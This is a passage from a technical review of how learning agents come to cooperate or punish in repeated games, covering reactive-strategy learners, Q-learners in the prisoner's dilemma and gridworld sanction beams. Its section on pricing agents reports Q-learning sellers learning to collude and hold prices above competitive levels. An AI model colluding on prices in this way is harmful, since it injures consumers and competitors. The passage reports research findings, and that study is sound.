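An agent's reciprocity p is its probability of cooperating after the co-player cooperated, and its forgiveness q is its probability of cooperating after the co-player defected. Written as (p, q), tit-for-tat is (1, 0), unconditional defection is (0, 0) and generous tit-for-tat is (1, x). Game theorists call such strategies reactive because they respond only to the co-player's last move. Wolfe and Plotkin keep both traits between 0.001 and 0.999, which amounts to a small rate of execution error.

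An agent that cooperates loses c = 1/2 and gives its co-player b = 1. Two cooperators earn 1/2 each per round, and two defectors earn nothing. If only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the cooperator loses 1/2. The game never ends and the agents do not discount future rewards, so only the long-run average reward matters.

Let r = p − q, which is how much more likely an agent is to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. If x₁ and x₂ are the shares of rounds in which two agents cooperate in the long run, then

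x₁ = q₁ + r₁x₂ and x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁.

Agent 1 earns bx₂ − cx₁ per round. Solving the two equations gives its payoff in terms of the traits:

π₁ = [ b(q₂ + r₂q₁) − c(q₁ + r₁q₂) ] / (1 − r₁r₂).

For each extra act of cooperation, agent 1 gives up c and gets r₂ extra acts from agent 2, worth br₂. Agent 1 therefore gains by cooperating more only if r₂ is greater than c/b, which is 1/2 here. Against a co-player with p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, agent 1 gives up 0.5 and gets back 0.7 for each extra act. If the co-player's forgiveness, q, rises to 0.6, agent 1 gets back only 0.3 and does better by cooperating less.

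At each learning step, every agent plays all the others and computes its gradient, the direction of change in p and q that would raise its average payoff fastest. All the agents then update p and q at once, each by its gradient multiplied by its learning rate η. Wolfe and Plotkin set every η to 0.2 in one condition and draw the rates evenly from 0.01 to 0.39 in the other, which keeps the average at 0.2. The starting strategies are random in both conditions, but the learning involves no chance.

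### How slow learners preserve reciprocity

In a random population, only about one agent in eight has r above 1/2. At first, every agent gains by lowering both traits, and the fast learners approach unconditional defection soonest.

Their defection changes what the slower agents learn. Reciprocity (p) matters only after a co-player has cooperated, and unconditional defectors almost never cooperate. In a population of only defectors, forgiveness (q) greatly reduces an agent's payoff and reciprocity barely does, so learning lowers q 999 times as fast as p. An agent that starts at q = 0.5 would lose its forgiveness in 3 steps with a learning rate of 0.39 and in 100 steps with a rate of 0.01. In both cases it would keep nearly all the reciprocity it still had.

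When learning rates vary, the slow learners have barely changed their strategies by the time the fast ones are defecting. The slow learners then stop forgiving but keep reciprocating. When rates are equal, agents with similar strategies change at a similar pace, and none lags long enough to benefit in this way.

Both populations reach a state in which every agent has the minimum forgiveness of 0.001, but their levels of reciprocity differ at that point.

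| | Equal learning rates | Varied learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity on entering the unforgiving state | Higher average, lower maximum | More unconditional defectors, but some highly reciprocal agents |
| Final strategy | Unconditional defection | Generous tit-for-tat |
| Final payoff per round | About 0 | About 0.5, close to the best possible |

The few agents with high reciprocity matter more than the average because they amplify each other's cooperation. If one cooperates slightly more, the other does too, which leads the first to cooperate more still, and so on. Under the gradient formula, when two agents with r = 0.9 play each other, each has an incentive to raise p that is about 42 times as strong as its incentive to lower p when playing an unconditional defector. At r = 0.7, the ratio is only 2.6.

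Wolfe and Plotkin tested the importance of this moment by swapping the populations' learning rates when they entered the unforgiving state. The population that had learned at varied rates still reached generous tit-for-tat after its agents all switched to the same, sufficiently low rate. The other population still ended in defection after its agents switched to varied rates. Variation in learning rates therefore acts early, by preserving reciprocity already present in the starting population.

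The unforgiving state lasts for thousands of steps because changing p has little effect on the payoffs of agents that rarely cooperate. In the varied population, agents eventually gather at the top of the reciprocity range. Those near tit-for-tat then begin to gain by forgiving, before any unconditional defectors have changed strategy. By step 5,800, every agent has the maximum reciprocity, and forgiveness averages 0.41.

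Forgiveness then rises towards 1 − c/b, or 1/2, the limit on safe generosity from the previous section. As the average approaches this limit, several of the most forgiving agents lower their reciprocity and exploit the others. Most of the population responds by forgiving less, and the exploiters return to full reciprocity. One agent in 2,500 had still not returned when the simulation stopped at step 25,000. To see what would happen later, Wolfe and Plotkin took a weighted sample of 125 agents, multiplied their learning rates by 100 and ran another 10 billion steps. The last exploiter returned, and the population moved very close to generous tit-for-tat.

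### What the theorems prove

The first theorem gives two tests for a population whose forgiveness is already at the minimum. Co-players with r above c/b pull an agent towards more reciprocity, and those below it pull towards less. The population reaches unconditional defection in a finite number of steps if the pull towards more reciprocity would be too weak even with every reciprocal co-player having its greatest possible influence. It reaches tit-for-tat in a finite number of steps if an unconditional defector would gain by becoming more reciprocal and forgiveness stays at its minimum. Both results hold for any mix of learning rates.

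Many populations pass neither the test for defection nor the test for tit-for-tat. A mixture of unconditional defectors and tit-for-tat players fails the test for defection if even one of 2,500 agents plays tit-for-tat, and passes the test for tit-for-tat if slightly more than a third do. Neither simulated population passed either test when it entered the unforgiving state. The equal-rate population passed the test for defection by step 1,900, but the varied population became more forgiving before it could pass the test for tit-for-tat. That test also relies on an artificial restriction, because agents would begin to forgive before all of them reached tit-for-tat. The evidence that varied learning rates lead to generous tit-for-tat therefore comes from the simulations.

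The second theorem concerns populations in which everyone has the maximum reciprocity. The only such population in which no agent gains by changing its forgiveness is the one where everyone has q = 0.499, which is 1 − c/b minus the small error rate. The theorem does not establish that the population will return to this state after a disturbance. When everyone plays this strategy, r is exactly c/b, so all possible strategies earn the same against it and no agent has an incentive to correct a small change.

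### Disturbances, population size and noise

A cooperative population is fragile when its agents have equal learning rates. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that if all the agents become slightly too forgiving by the same amount, the population never returns to generous tit-for-tat. The proof requires a learning rate of at most 0.25 in this game, and they used 0.2.

They also ran 500 simulations per condition in which they took populations of 250 agents that had been playing generous tit-for-tat and moved a random share of the agents a small distance in random directions. No agent regained the maximum reciprocity in any run with equal learning rates, but every agent did in every run with varied rates, because the slow learners again preserved the reciprocity that the others had lost.

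This recovery happens through further learning over many games, unlike recovery in a forced-deviation test. After a single forced defection, two agents with p near 1 and q near 0.5 would defect about once more between them, on average, before returning to cooperation.

The effect of varied learning rates depends on the payoffs. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 25 populations at each combination of benefit-to-cost ratio, variation in learning rates and population size. At some low ratios, no amount of variation produced cooperation. At some intermediate ratios, populations cooperated only if learning rates varied enough. In populations of 10, the outcome often depended on chance, while populations of 1,000 had a sharp boundary between cooperation and defection. Large populations behave more predictably because their random starting strategies include a similar range of reciprocity each time.

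Random noise can replace variation in learning rates. When Wolfe and Plotkin added a small random change to every update, a population with equal rates also approached generous tit-for-tat. But of 1,000 isolated pairs that learned with noise, 98.9% fell below 5% cooperation. The noise in the pairs was only a tenth of the lower level used in the population, so the two experiments differ in more than the number of agents.

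### Learners that meet one partner at a time

Selfish learners in fixed pairs usually fail to cooperate even without noise. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated 100,000 pairs of learners. Each learner started with a random memory-one strategy and kept any small change that raised its own payoff. The benefit of cooperating was twice the cost, as in Wolfe and Plotkin's model. Only about 6% of the pairs ended in mutual cooperation.

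In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) found that changing partners can reverse this result. They gave 1,000 agents random memory-one strategies and the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. At each step an agent met a random partner, played a game of about 10,000 rounds, and adjusted its strategy slightly along the gradient of its payoff against that partner. When the agents stayed in fixed pairs, their average payoff ended close to 1, the payoff for mutual defection. When any agent could meet any other, the average eventually reached 3, the payoff for full cooperation. Small groups of more than two did not reliably do as well.

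They also modelled an infinite population with reactive strategies, which followed much the same path as Wolfe and Plotkin's varied population. After 400 learning steps, most agents were close to unconditional defection. By step 3,000, the remaining agents near tit-for-tat had made cooperation worthwhile for others, and the population was moving away from defection. By step 10,000, agents reciprocated cooperation and forgave some defections, but too few for others to exploit them.

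All the agents in this study learned at the same rate, so forgiving cooperation does not require variation in learning rates. Wolfe and Plotkin attribute the difference between the two results to the brief, random encounters. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because their agents follow the average gradient over all partners, and the infinite-population model reaches cooperation using only that gradient.

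The payoffs and starting strategies also differ, and both differences make it easier to escape defection. With the standard payoffs, an agent in a defecting population loses 1 point by cooperating alone and gains 4 when a partner cooperates in return. Cooperating more therefore increases an agent's payoff if the partner's r is above 1/4, compared with 1/2 in Wolfe and Plotkin's game. The infinite-population model also starts with more extreme strategies. About 4% of its agents begin with both traits within 0.1 of tit-for-tat, compared with 1% in an evenly spread population.

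McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin stress that the result depends on initial diversity. If every agent begins as an unconditional defector, changing partners doesn't help. Even in pairs, the initial amount of cooperation doesn't reliably predict the outcome. A pair of unconditional cooperators and a pair of tit-for-tat players both start with full cooperation, but the unconditional cooperators learn to defect while the tit-for-tat players continue to cooperate. Tit-for-tat survives here because the agents make small changes, whereas the players in the previous section, who jumped straight to the best reply, abandoned it.

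### Random fluctuations between two Q-learners

Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied two agents that learn by an algorithm closely related to Q-learning and remember only the previous round. When exploration is rare, their only stable strategies are the three that Usui and Ueda identified: unconditional defection, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift. Of these, only win-stay, lose-shift recovers reliably from errors.

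To isolate the effect of chance on learning, Barfuss and Meylahn first removed it by updating the agents with exact averages, as if each had collected unlimited experience between changes of strategy. When the agents started from random value estimates, at most 40–50% of pairs learned win-stay, lose-shift. The share was this high only when the learning and exploration rates were both below about 0.1.

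Barfuss and Meylahn then let the agents learn from limited samples, so luck affected every update. In simulations with 2,048 or 4,096 rounds between updates, the share of pairs playing win-stay, lose-shift rose steadily to more than 80%, while the shares playing the other two strategies rose and then fell. They hypothesize that random fluctuations push pairs out of those two strategies more easily than out of win-stay, lose-shift. More randomness is not always better, since the amount of experience between updates had no consistent effect across settings, and an exploration rate of 0.3 led to little cooperation.

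Their stability formulas also give a reason why patient learners may abandon grim trigger during training. When two grim agents are defecting against each other, one that cooperates usually loses a little, but its partner may explore and cooperate in the same round, which restarts cooperation. For a patient agent, this chance outweighs the small loss. With Barfuss and Meylahn's payoffs of 1.5 for defecting alone, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −0.2 for cooperating alone, and an exploration rate of 0.1, grim trigger is stable only at discount factors below about 0.90. Their noisy simulations used a discount factor of 0.99, at which grim trigger could not last.

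### Where the models agree, and why they cannot produce grim agents

In all three models, variety or chance lets learners escape unconditional defection. Wolfe and Plotkin's slow learners preserve reciprocal strategies while the rest of the population defects. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin's large population starts with enough of these strategies to change what others learn. Chance moves Barfuss and Meylahn's pairs between stable strategies. Chance was enough for two of Barfuss and Meylahn's Q-learners to escape defection on their own, but not for Wolfe and Plotkin's noisy pairs, which could not represent win-stay, lose-shift.

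Nowak finds a similar role for diversity when agents imitate successful strategies and occasionally adopt random new ones. In his model, cooperation usually breaks down because reciprocators gradually become too lenient. Frequent new strategies slow this drift in large populations, but in a population of 100 they shorten the periods of cooperation. With 1,000 agents, strong selection, and new strategies in 0.5–5% of updates, the population cooperates nearly all the time. Imitation can therefore sustain cooperation under these conditions, although Wolfe and Plotkin contrast their own stable outcome with the endless cycles of cooperation and defection in earlier imitation models.

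None of the reactive agents in these models can play grim trigger, because grim trigger keeps defecting in response to its own last move, which reactive agents ignore. When a partner cooperates again after a punishment, a reactive agent cooperates with probability p, as it would after any other cooperative move. Even in Wolfe and Plotkin's unforgiving state, the most reciprocal agents are close to tit-for-tat and resume cooperating as soon as their partner does. The collapse of forgiveness is therefore evidence that learners can stop tolerating defections, but not that they learn to punish one defection for the rest of the game.

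Grim trigger might well have appeared if Wolfe and Plotkin's agents could have represented it. Baek and colleagues simulated imitation among all sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies in populations of 100. Win-stay, lose-shift was the most common strategy when the cost of cooperation was low, but unconditional defection and grim trigger predominated above a critical cost. With weak selection, unconditional defection overtook win-stay, lose-shift at a cost of about 46% of the benefit, and the cost for Wolfe and Plotkin's agents is 50%. Wolfe and Plotkin note that a larger set of strategies might change the unforgiving state.

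Their agents also calculate exact gradients against the whole population, while a typical reinforcement learner, such as an agent in Cleanup or Harvest, has to estimate the effect of its behaviour from the rewards of a limited number of episodes. Wolfe and Plotkin leave open whether learning from a sample of opponents would make defection or generous tit-for-tat more likely. Their model has no space, images or long sequences of actions, so a slow learner differs only in taking smaller gradient steps. In a gridworld like Cleanup, a slow learner may also take longer to discover how to clean the river, and it then has no early cooperation to preserve.

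## Experiments with Q-learning agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Unlike the reactive agents in the previous section, a Q-learning agent that remembers one round can play grim trigger, and it learns from its own rewards instead of exact gradients. In the most extensive experiments with such agents, Kasberger and colleagues found that those trained in fixed pairs almost never used grim trigger to sustain cooperation, but when agents changed partners, it became their main way of cooperating.

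### Twelve versions of the game

In these experiments, a player earns 50 points for defecting alone, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for cooperating alone. Kasberger and colleagues set the reward R for mutual cooperation at 32, 40 or 48 and the discount factor γ at 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95, giving twelve games. The table applies the deterrence formulas from the section on game theory to these payoffs.

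| Reward R | Lowest γ for grim trigger | For tit-for-tat | For win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.90 | None |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

At R = 32, a defector gains 18 points and loses only 7 in a round of mutual defection, so win-stay, lose-shift never deters defection. At R = 48, the gain is only 2 points, so almost any punishment is enough to deter it.

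Two agents play a single uninterrupted game throughout training and learn by the Q-learning rule from the first section. In the baseline setting, the learning rate is 0.15, and the probability that an agent chooses at random starts near 100% and falls to 1% after about 8,800 rounds. Kasberger and colleagues measure exploration by ν, the expected number of times an agent tries a given action in a given situation through random choice. They set ν to 20 in the baseline and varied it from 4 to 1,000. They also varied the learning rate and gave agents a memory of one, two or three rounds. They ran each of the 900 combinations of game and settings 1,000 times.

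Training ends when neither agent has changed its preferred action in any situation for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds. The agents then play another 1,000 rounds without learning, and the cooperation rates come from these rounds.

### Estimating strategies from forced deviations

A memory-one agent's strategy is easy to read from its eight value estimates. Agents with longer memories have too many possible strategies to sort by hand, so Kasberger and colleagues used strategy frequency estimation, a method economists developed for laboratory data on people.

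The method starts with a list of candidate strategies, here 25. It assumes that each player follows one of them but makes a random mistake with probability 1 − σ in every round. If a player's moves match a candidate in m rounds and differ from it in n rounds, that candidate would produce the record with probability σᵐ(1 − σ)ⁿ. The method then finds the value of σ and the mix of candidates that make the full set of records most likely. For example, if σ is 0.9 and an agent's moves match tit-for-tat in 28 of 30 rounds but grim trigger in only 20, the record is about 43 million times as likely under tit-for-tat as under grim trigger.

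Trained agents make no mistakes of their own, so Kasberger and colleagues continued each game for 50 rounds, forced one agent to deviate in three random rounds, and analysed only the other agent's moves. They wanted to identify that agent's rule, whereas the forced-deviation tests on pricing agents were used to time the recovery.

For memory-one agents, the estimates can be checked against the value tables, and most differ by only a few percentage points. In the worst case, the method classed 80% of agents as unconditional defectors when the tables showed 68%. Estimates for longer memories are less reliable. With a memory of three rounds, σ falls to about 0.84 in the most cooperative games, so roughly one move in six does not fit the strategy the method assigns.

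### What agents learn with a fixed partner

The next table gives the percentage of rounds in which memory-one agents cooperated under the baseline settings, followed by the percentage for people playing the same game.

| Discount factor | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 21 | 3 / 45 |
| 0.75 | 0 / 19 | 0.4 / 60 | 31 / 68 |
| 0.9 | 9 / 36 | 39 / 80 | 66 / 89 |
| 0.95 | 38 / 52 | 55 / 83 | 60 / 88 |

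Kasberger and colleagues conclude that agents cooperate only if grim trigger is an equilibrium, and not always then. The evidence for the "only if" claim comes from one game, since grim trigger is an equilibrium in the other eleven. In several of those eleven, the agents hardly cooperated either. At γ = 0.75 and R = 40, for example, grim trigger has a higher expected payoff than always defecting if the partner is at least 27% likely to play grim trigger, yet the agents cooperated in 0.4% of rounds.

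The agents' value tables show how they cooperated. The percentages are of memory-one agents in the five games where cooperation was most common at high discount factors.

| Game | Always defect | Win-stay, lose-shift | Win-shift, lose-shift | Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | Grim trigger | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.95, R = 32 | 34 | 10 | 2 | 17 | 9 | 0 | 28 |
| γ = 0.9, R = 40 | 43 | 18 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
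| γ = 0.95, R = 40 | 23 | 18 | 9 | 19 | 13 | 0 | 18 |
| γ = 0.9, R = 48 | 3 | 15 | 56 | 8 | 11 | 0 | 7 |
| γ = 0.95, R = 48 | 3 | 10 | 64 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 10 |

Win-shift, lose-shift cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. Two agents that use it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate half the time. At R = 48, this strategy becomes more common when the discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.95, which is why cooperation falls from 66% to 60%.

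A forced-deviation test could easily make these agents look forgiving. If one of them defects in a round when both were due to cooperate, both defect in the next round and cooperate in the one after. But they would also have defected in the next round if both had cooperated, so they do not reward a partner for cooperating. An unconditional defector earns slightly more against this strategy than another win-shift, lose-shift player, 37.5 points a round instead of 36.5 at R = 48.

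Strategies from the grim trigger family make up at most an estimated 0.1% at any memory length under the baseline settings. However, an agent with a grim player's value table keeps defecting if it is already in mutual defection when training ends, so Kasberger and colleagues count it as an unconditional defector. They describe this case as relatively frequent. Such an agent has no separate estimate for the first round of a game, so its table does not show whether it would open a new game by cooperating. The experiment therefore shows that grim pairs do not sustain cooperation until the end of training, but not that agents never learn grim responses.

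### Exploration and memory

More exploration has opposite effects in different games. The table gives cooperation rates in percent.

| Game | Memory 1, ν = 20 | Memory 1, ν = 1,000 | Memory 2, ν = 20 | Memory 2, ν = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.95, R = 32 | 38 | 8 | 33 | 8 |
| γ = 0.9, R = 40 | 39 | 20 | 42 | 17 |
| γ = 0.95, R = 40 | 55 | 85 | 45 | 97 |
| γ = 0.9, R = 48 | 66 | 81 | 59 | 100 |
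| γ = 0.95, R = 48 | 60 | 91 | 49 | 100 |

At γ = 0.95 and R = 32, 92% of memory-one agents learn to defect unconditionally if they explore extensively. Kasberger and colleagues find this notable because they regard win-stay, lose-shift as an equilibrium of that game. It is not an equilibrium by the threshold above, because defecting gains 18 points and the punishment takes away only 7. Longer exploration may have removed cooperation that the incentives did not support. That cannot explain the fall in cooperation at γ = 0.9 and R = 40, where win-stay, lose-shift is well above its threshold.

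In the four games with γ of at least 0.9 and R of at least 40, win-stay, lose-shift becomes steadily more common as exploration increases and is the most common strategy when ν is at least 100. Win-shift, lose-shift becomes less common at high levels of exploration. Kasberger and colleagues also kept the chance of a random choice at 5% or more throughout training. In the most cooperative games, this produced more win-stay, lose-shift players and more unconditional cooperators.

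Grim trigger does badly under these conditions. Half of an agent's random choices match the move it would have made anyway, so a 5% chance of choosing at random changes 2.5% of moves. Cooperation between two grim agents then lasts about 20 rounds on average and takes about 1,600 rounds to return.

Under baseline exploration, win-stay, lose-shift nearly disappears when agents have longer memories. At γ = 0.95 and R = 40, its estimated share falls from 19% with a memory of one round to 0.8% with two and 0.2% with three. Variants of tit-for-tat become more common: at γ = 0.9 and R = 40, a second round of memory raises their combined share from about 8% to 31%, including 9% for tit-for-two-tats, which is lenient as well as forgiving.

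Kasberger and colleagues conclude that memory makes strategies more lenient and more forgiving, but the evidence for leniency is clearer. Their "forgiving" category includes tit-for-tat and its variants but excludes win-stay, lose-shift, which also returns to cooperation after punishing. Part of the measured increase in forgiveness may therefore come from strategies in this category replacing win-stay, lose-shift.

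### How Q-learners get out of mutual defection

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) shows how agents that begin by defecting can learn win-stay, lose-shift. In the model, the two players share one value table, so they always have the same strategy.

In an example with Kasberger and colleagues' payoffs, R = 48 and γ = 0.9, the agents first explore at random for a long time. Against a random partner, defecting earns an average of 37.5 points a round and cooperating earns 30. The agents therefore value defecting at 375 and cooperating at 367.5 in every situation, so they start to defect when exploration stops. Learning then proceeds in three steps.

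1. Both agents defect and earn 25 points a round, so their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls from 375 towards 250. Once it drops below 367.5, they start to cooperate after mutual defection.
2. They now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which is win-shift, lose-shift. Their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 375 towards 359, the value of continuing to alternate. Once it drops below 367.5, they start to cooperate after mutual cooperation too.
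3. Mutual cooperation now continues, and their estimate for it rises towards 480. They still defect if only one of them cooperated in the previous round, so they are playing win-stay, lose-shift.

The agents make this transition because their early estimates for cooperating are too high for a setting where everyone defects. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation had started below 359, they would have stayed at the second step. Stopping there may be how many of Kasberger and colleagues' pairs came to alternate, although changing the initial estimates had little effect on which strategies those agents learned.

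Bertrand and colleagues prove that, without exploration, the sequence always occurs if the initial estimates fall within certain ranges. They also prove that agents that explore rarely and have a small enough learning rate very probably reach either the win-stay, lose-shift strategy or the alternating one. In simulations with γ = 0.6, agents that explored in 20% of rounds did not learn to cooperate.

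They also trained a small deep Q-network, first against a random player and then against itself. After about 6,000 iterations it learned win-stay, lose-shift, the same strategy as in the proof, but it went through different steps to get there. The network first learned to cooperate after its partner alone had defected, and unlearned this only at the end.

The shared table makes the transition easier because both players change their behaviour at the same time. If one of two independent agents starts to cooperate first, it earns 12 points instead of 48 and lowers its estimate of the value of cooperating. Bertrand and colleagues call the assumption of a shared table the main limitation of their analysis. Kasberger and colleagues' agents had separate tables, and many pairs never left mutual defection.

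### Responses that agents rarely practise

In the version without exploration, the agents never experience a one-sided defection, because two players with the same deterministic strategy always make the same move after a symmetric round. Their estimates for what to do after such a defection therefore never change, and they retaliate only because their initial estimates favored defection. If those estimates had favored cooperation, the same training would have produced unconditional cooperators.

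An agent can learn how to respond to a defection only from the defections that occur during its training. With a learning rate of 0.15, the initial estimate of an action's value still makes up 52% of the current one after four updates and 4% after twenty. Even twenty updates may not be enough if they come early in training. Most random moves happen then, when the partner is also choosing at random, so the agent may learn how to respond to a random partner rather than to the one it faces later.

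An agent with a longer memory distinguishes more situations, so it gets less practice in each one. An agent that remembers three rounds distinguishes 64 situations, compared with four for an agent that remembers one round. Kasberger and colleagues therefore made exploration decline one sixteenth as fast for the agents with three-round memory. This kept ν, the average number of times an agent would try each action in each situation by chance alone, at 20 instead of 1.25. An agent that sees images of a gridworld can face far more than 64 situations.

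The agents get much more practice at responding to mutual defection, the only situation in which win-stay, lose-shift and grim trigger differ. Two win-stay, lose-shift players cooperate in the round after mutual defection, while two grim players do so only if both explore in that round. In a single uninterrupted game, agents that start by defecting and learn to cooperate after mutual defection have also learned to restore cooperation after a punishment. This is probably a large part of why fixed pairs so rarely cooperate through grim trigger.

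### What changes when agents change partners

Kasberger and colleagues also divided training into separate games. After each round, the game ended with probability 1 − γ, so games lasted 20 rounds on average at γ = 0.95. The agents had separate estimates for the opening move, so they could learn to open with cooperation without also learning to cooperate after mutual defection.

When the two agents kept playing each other, the results barely changed. Win-stay, lose-shift and win-shift, lose-shift still accounted for most of the cooperation. But when agents were in a group of ten and played each new game with a random member, cooperation fell below 10% in every game except those with γ = 0.95 and R of at least 40. Win-shift, lose-shift disappeared, and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy.

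Fixed pairs also played separate games, so these alone cannot explain the change. A more likely reason is that agents in a group also meet partners who defect unconditionally. Against such a partner, win-stay, lose-shift cooperates every other round and earns 18.5 points on average, while grim trigger earns 25 after the first round. Forgiver had the same weakness in Zagorsky and colleagues' simulations, where grim trigger did best when the benefit of cooperation was low. Kasberger and colleagues point out that training also lasts longer in groups, because all ten agents have to settle on a strategy, and that this could explain some of the difference.

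In McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin's model, by contrast, changing partners helped a large population escape defection, although small groups did not reliably do as well. Whether new partners help therefore depends on the size of the population and how its members learn.

People in laboratory experiments also change partners after each game. Kasberger and colleagues recruited 240 participants for the four games with γ of at least 0.9 and R of at least 40. Participants played up to 15 games per session, with partners drawn from groups of ten. The table gives the estimated percentage of participants using each type of strategy.

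| Game | Tit-for-tat and variants | Grim trigger and variants | Ordinary grim trigger only |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, R = 40 | 53 | 30 | 9 |
| γ = 0.9, R = 48 | 69 | 17 | 0 |
| γ = 0.95, R = 40 | 83 | 12 | 3 |
| γ = 0.95, R = 48 | 44 | 49 | 7 |

Together, grim strategies account for 12–49% of participants, but most of these people tolerated one or two rounds with a defection before they stopped cooperating for good. They were lenient but unforgiving, whereas agents in fixed pairs mostly learned to punish the first defection and later resume cooperating. The percentages are uncertain because each row covers only about 60 people, and a lenient grim player behaves just like a patient tit-for-tat player until someone defects several times in a row.

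In the 2024 version of the paper, Kasberger and colleagues also had two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, play each other. The copies cooperated about 75–80% of the time, and neither the reward nor the discount factor made much difference. Their estimated strategies included grim trigger, tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift and unconditional cooperation.

### Price wars that fade

Pricing agents can vary both how long and how severely they punish, whereas agents in the prisoner's dilemma can vary only how long. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, two sellers chose among 15 prices and remembered the last price each had charged. After a forced price cut, the price war usually ended within five to seven periods. Prices stayed well above the competitive level even at the start of the war, and more than 95% of the price cuts left the seller that made them worse off. With three or four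 sellers, punishments tended to be longer and harsher.

Calvano and colleagues never observed grim trigger. They argue that while sellers explore, one of them will eventually cut its price by chance, and two grim sellers would then be stuck in a price war until both happened to try higher prices at the same time. This argument may have a limit, because grim trigger did emerge in Kasberger and colleagues' groups of ten, where a breakdown of cooperation lasted only until the end of a short game.

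In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) studied sellers that took turns setting prices. They could learn to collude in equilibrium when they had few prices to choose from, but as the number of prices grew, they increasingly settled into asymmetric cycles with prices above the competitive level. After a deviation, prices fell and then gradually recovered, as in Calvano and colleagues' experiments.

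These price wars may not be the deliberate, limited punishments they resemble. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, whose results are described in the first section, found that sellers also cut prices after a rival had raised its price, which suggests that much of the response was not specific to defection. Lack of practice could explain this. A seller in Calvano and colleagues' setting has 3,375 value estimates, compared with eight for a memory-one agent in the prisoner's dilemma, and many of them are for price combinations that rarely occur once the sellers have settled.

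Indirect evidence also suggests that incentives affect what pricing agents learn. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) studied Q-learning sellers that could see whether demand was high or low. Patient sellers charged more when demand was high. Less patient sellers lowered their prices in booms, when undercutting a rival is most tempting, and kept them relatively high in downturns. This pattern would fit sellers whom the threat of punishment restrains only up to a point, but the threat could be either a short price war or a permanent one.

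## Punishment beams and sanctions in Cleanup and Harvest

In most versions of Cleanup and Harvest, agents can punish a free-rider by firing a beam at it, rather than by defecting as they would have to in the prisoner's dilemma. But selfish agents may also use the beam to get rid of competitors, so frequent firing is not evidence that agents are punishing offences.

### Fines and removals

Some beams deduct points. In the games used in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), a hit takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target, as much as the target earns from 50 apples. A miss takes no points.

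Other beams remove the target from the game for a while. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced a version of Harvest in which the target disappears for 25 steps and neither agent gains or loses points directly. The target misses 2.5% of a 1,000-step episode, and the shooter loses only the time it spent chasing and aiming.

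Removing a rival benefits a selfish shooter immediately, because fewer agents are left to compete for the apples. A fine benefits the shooter only if the target behaves better afterwards, and the shooter has to share that benefit with everyone else. Designers who want agents to use fines therefore usually give the agents an extra incentive.

The rules fix how long the penalty from each hit lasts, so a single shot cannot show whether the shooter is grim or forgiving. A grim agent would have to keep hitting the same offender even after it had started to cooperate. With 25-step removals, it would take 40 hits to keep one agent out for a whole 1,000-step episode. The shooter would also need to recognise the offender and remember the offence, and many of the agents in these studies cannot do both.

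### How selfish agents save the orchard

Perolat and colleagues trained twelve deep Q-networks in Harvest, each rewarded only for the apples it ate. An agent alone in a small orchard learned to harvest almost optimally. The group of twelve went through three stages.

For about the first 900 episodes, the agents were still inefficient and apples remained plentiful. Firing the beam brought no benefit, so they soon stopped using it. Between about episode 900 and episode 1,500, they became so good at harvesting that they stripped the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random.

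The agents then learned to use the beam. When apples are scarce, an agent that removes a rival can eat the apples the rival would have taken. The agents gradually began to fire when apples were more plentiful too. With fewer agents harvesting at a time, the apples had time to regrow, and the total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably.

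The orchard survived because agents excluded one another rather than because they held back. They could not have been punishing particular offenders for past behaviour, such as taking the last apple of a patch 50 steps earlier, because each agent sees itself in blue and all others in red, and its network receives only the current image. Perolat and colleagues measured conflict by the average number of agents not in time-out, which shows how often agents hit each other but not whom they hit.

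Exclusion can look like lasting punishment. In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It drove the others out of a small territory and harvested sustainably there, while they stripped most of the remaining map. All intruders looked the same to this agent, so it would have fired just as readily at one that had never taken an apple. Someone counting only its hits might wrongly conclude that it never forgave intruders.

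The orchard does not recover in every version of the game. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) trained ten selfish deep Q-networks in a version of Harvest with a removal beam. The agents' average return peaked at about 67 apples early in training and then fell to about 50. The average step at which they earned their rewards fell from about 480 to 260 because they stripped the orchard earlier and earlier.

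Hughes and colleagues found that groups of five selfish agents failed to reach good outcomes in both Cleanup and Harvest. When only two agents play Cleanup, one may end up doing all the work. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) ran ten trials at each of two difficulty levels, and in all twenty, one selfish agent cleaned the river while the other free-rode.

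These agents had a fining beam and a recurrent network that could remember past events, and each had only one co-player, so it was clear who was free-riding. The cleaner could in principle have learned to fine its partner until the partner helped. Instead, both agents quickly learned not to fine each other, because random firing early in training had pushed their scores below zero.

### Envy and guilt

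To give agents a reason to cooperate or punish, Hughes and colleagues adapted a model that economists use to explain why people care about unequal payoffs. In a group of five, agent i receives the modified reward

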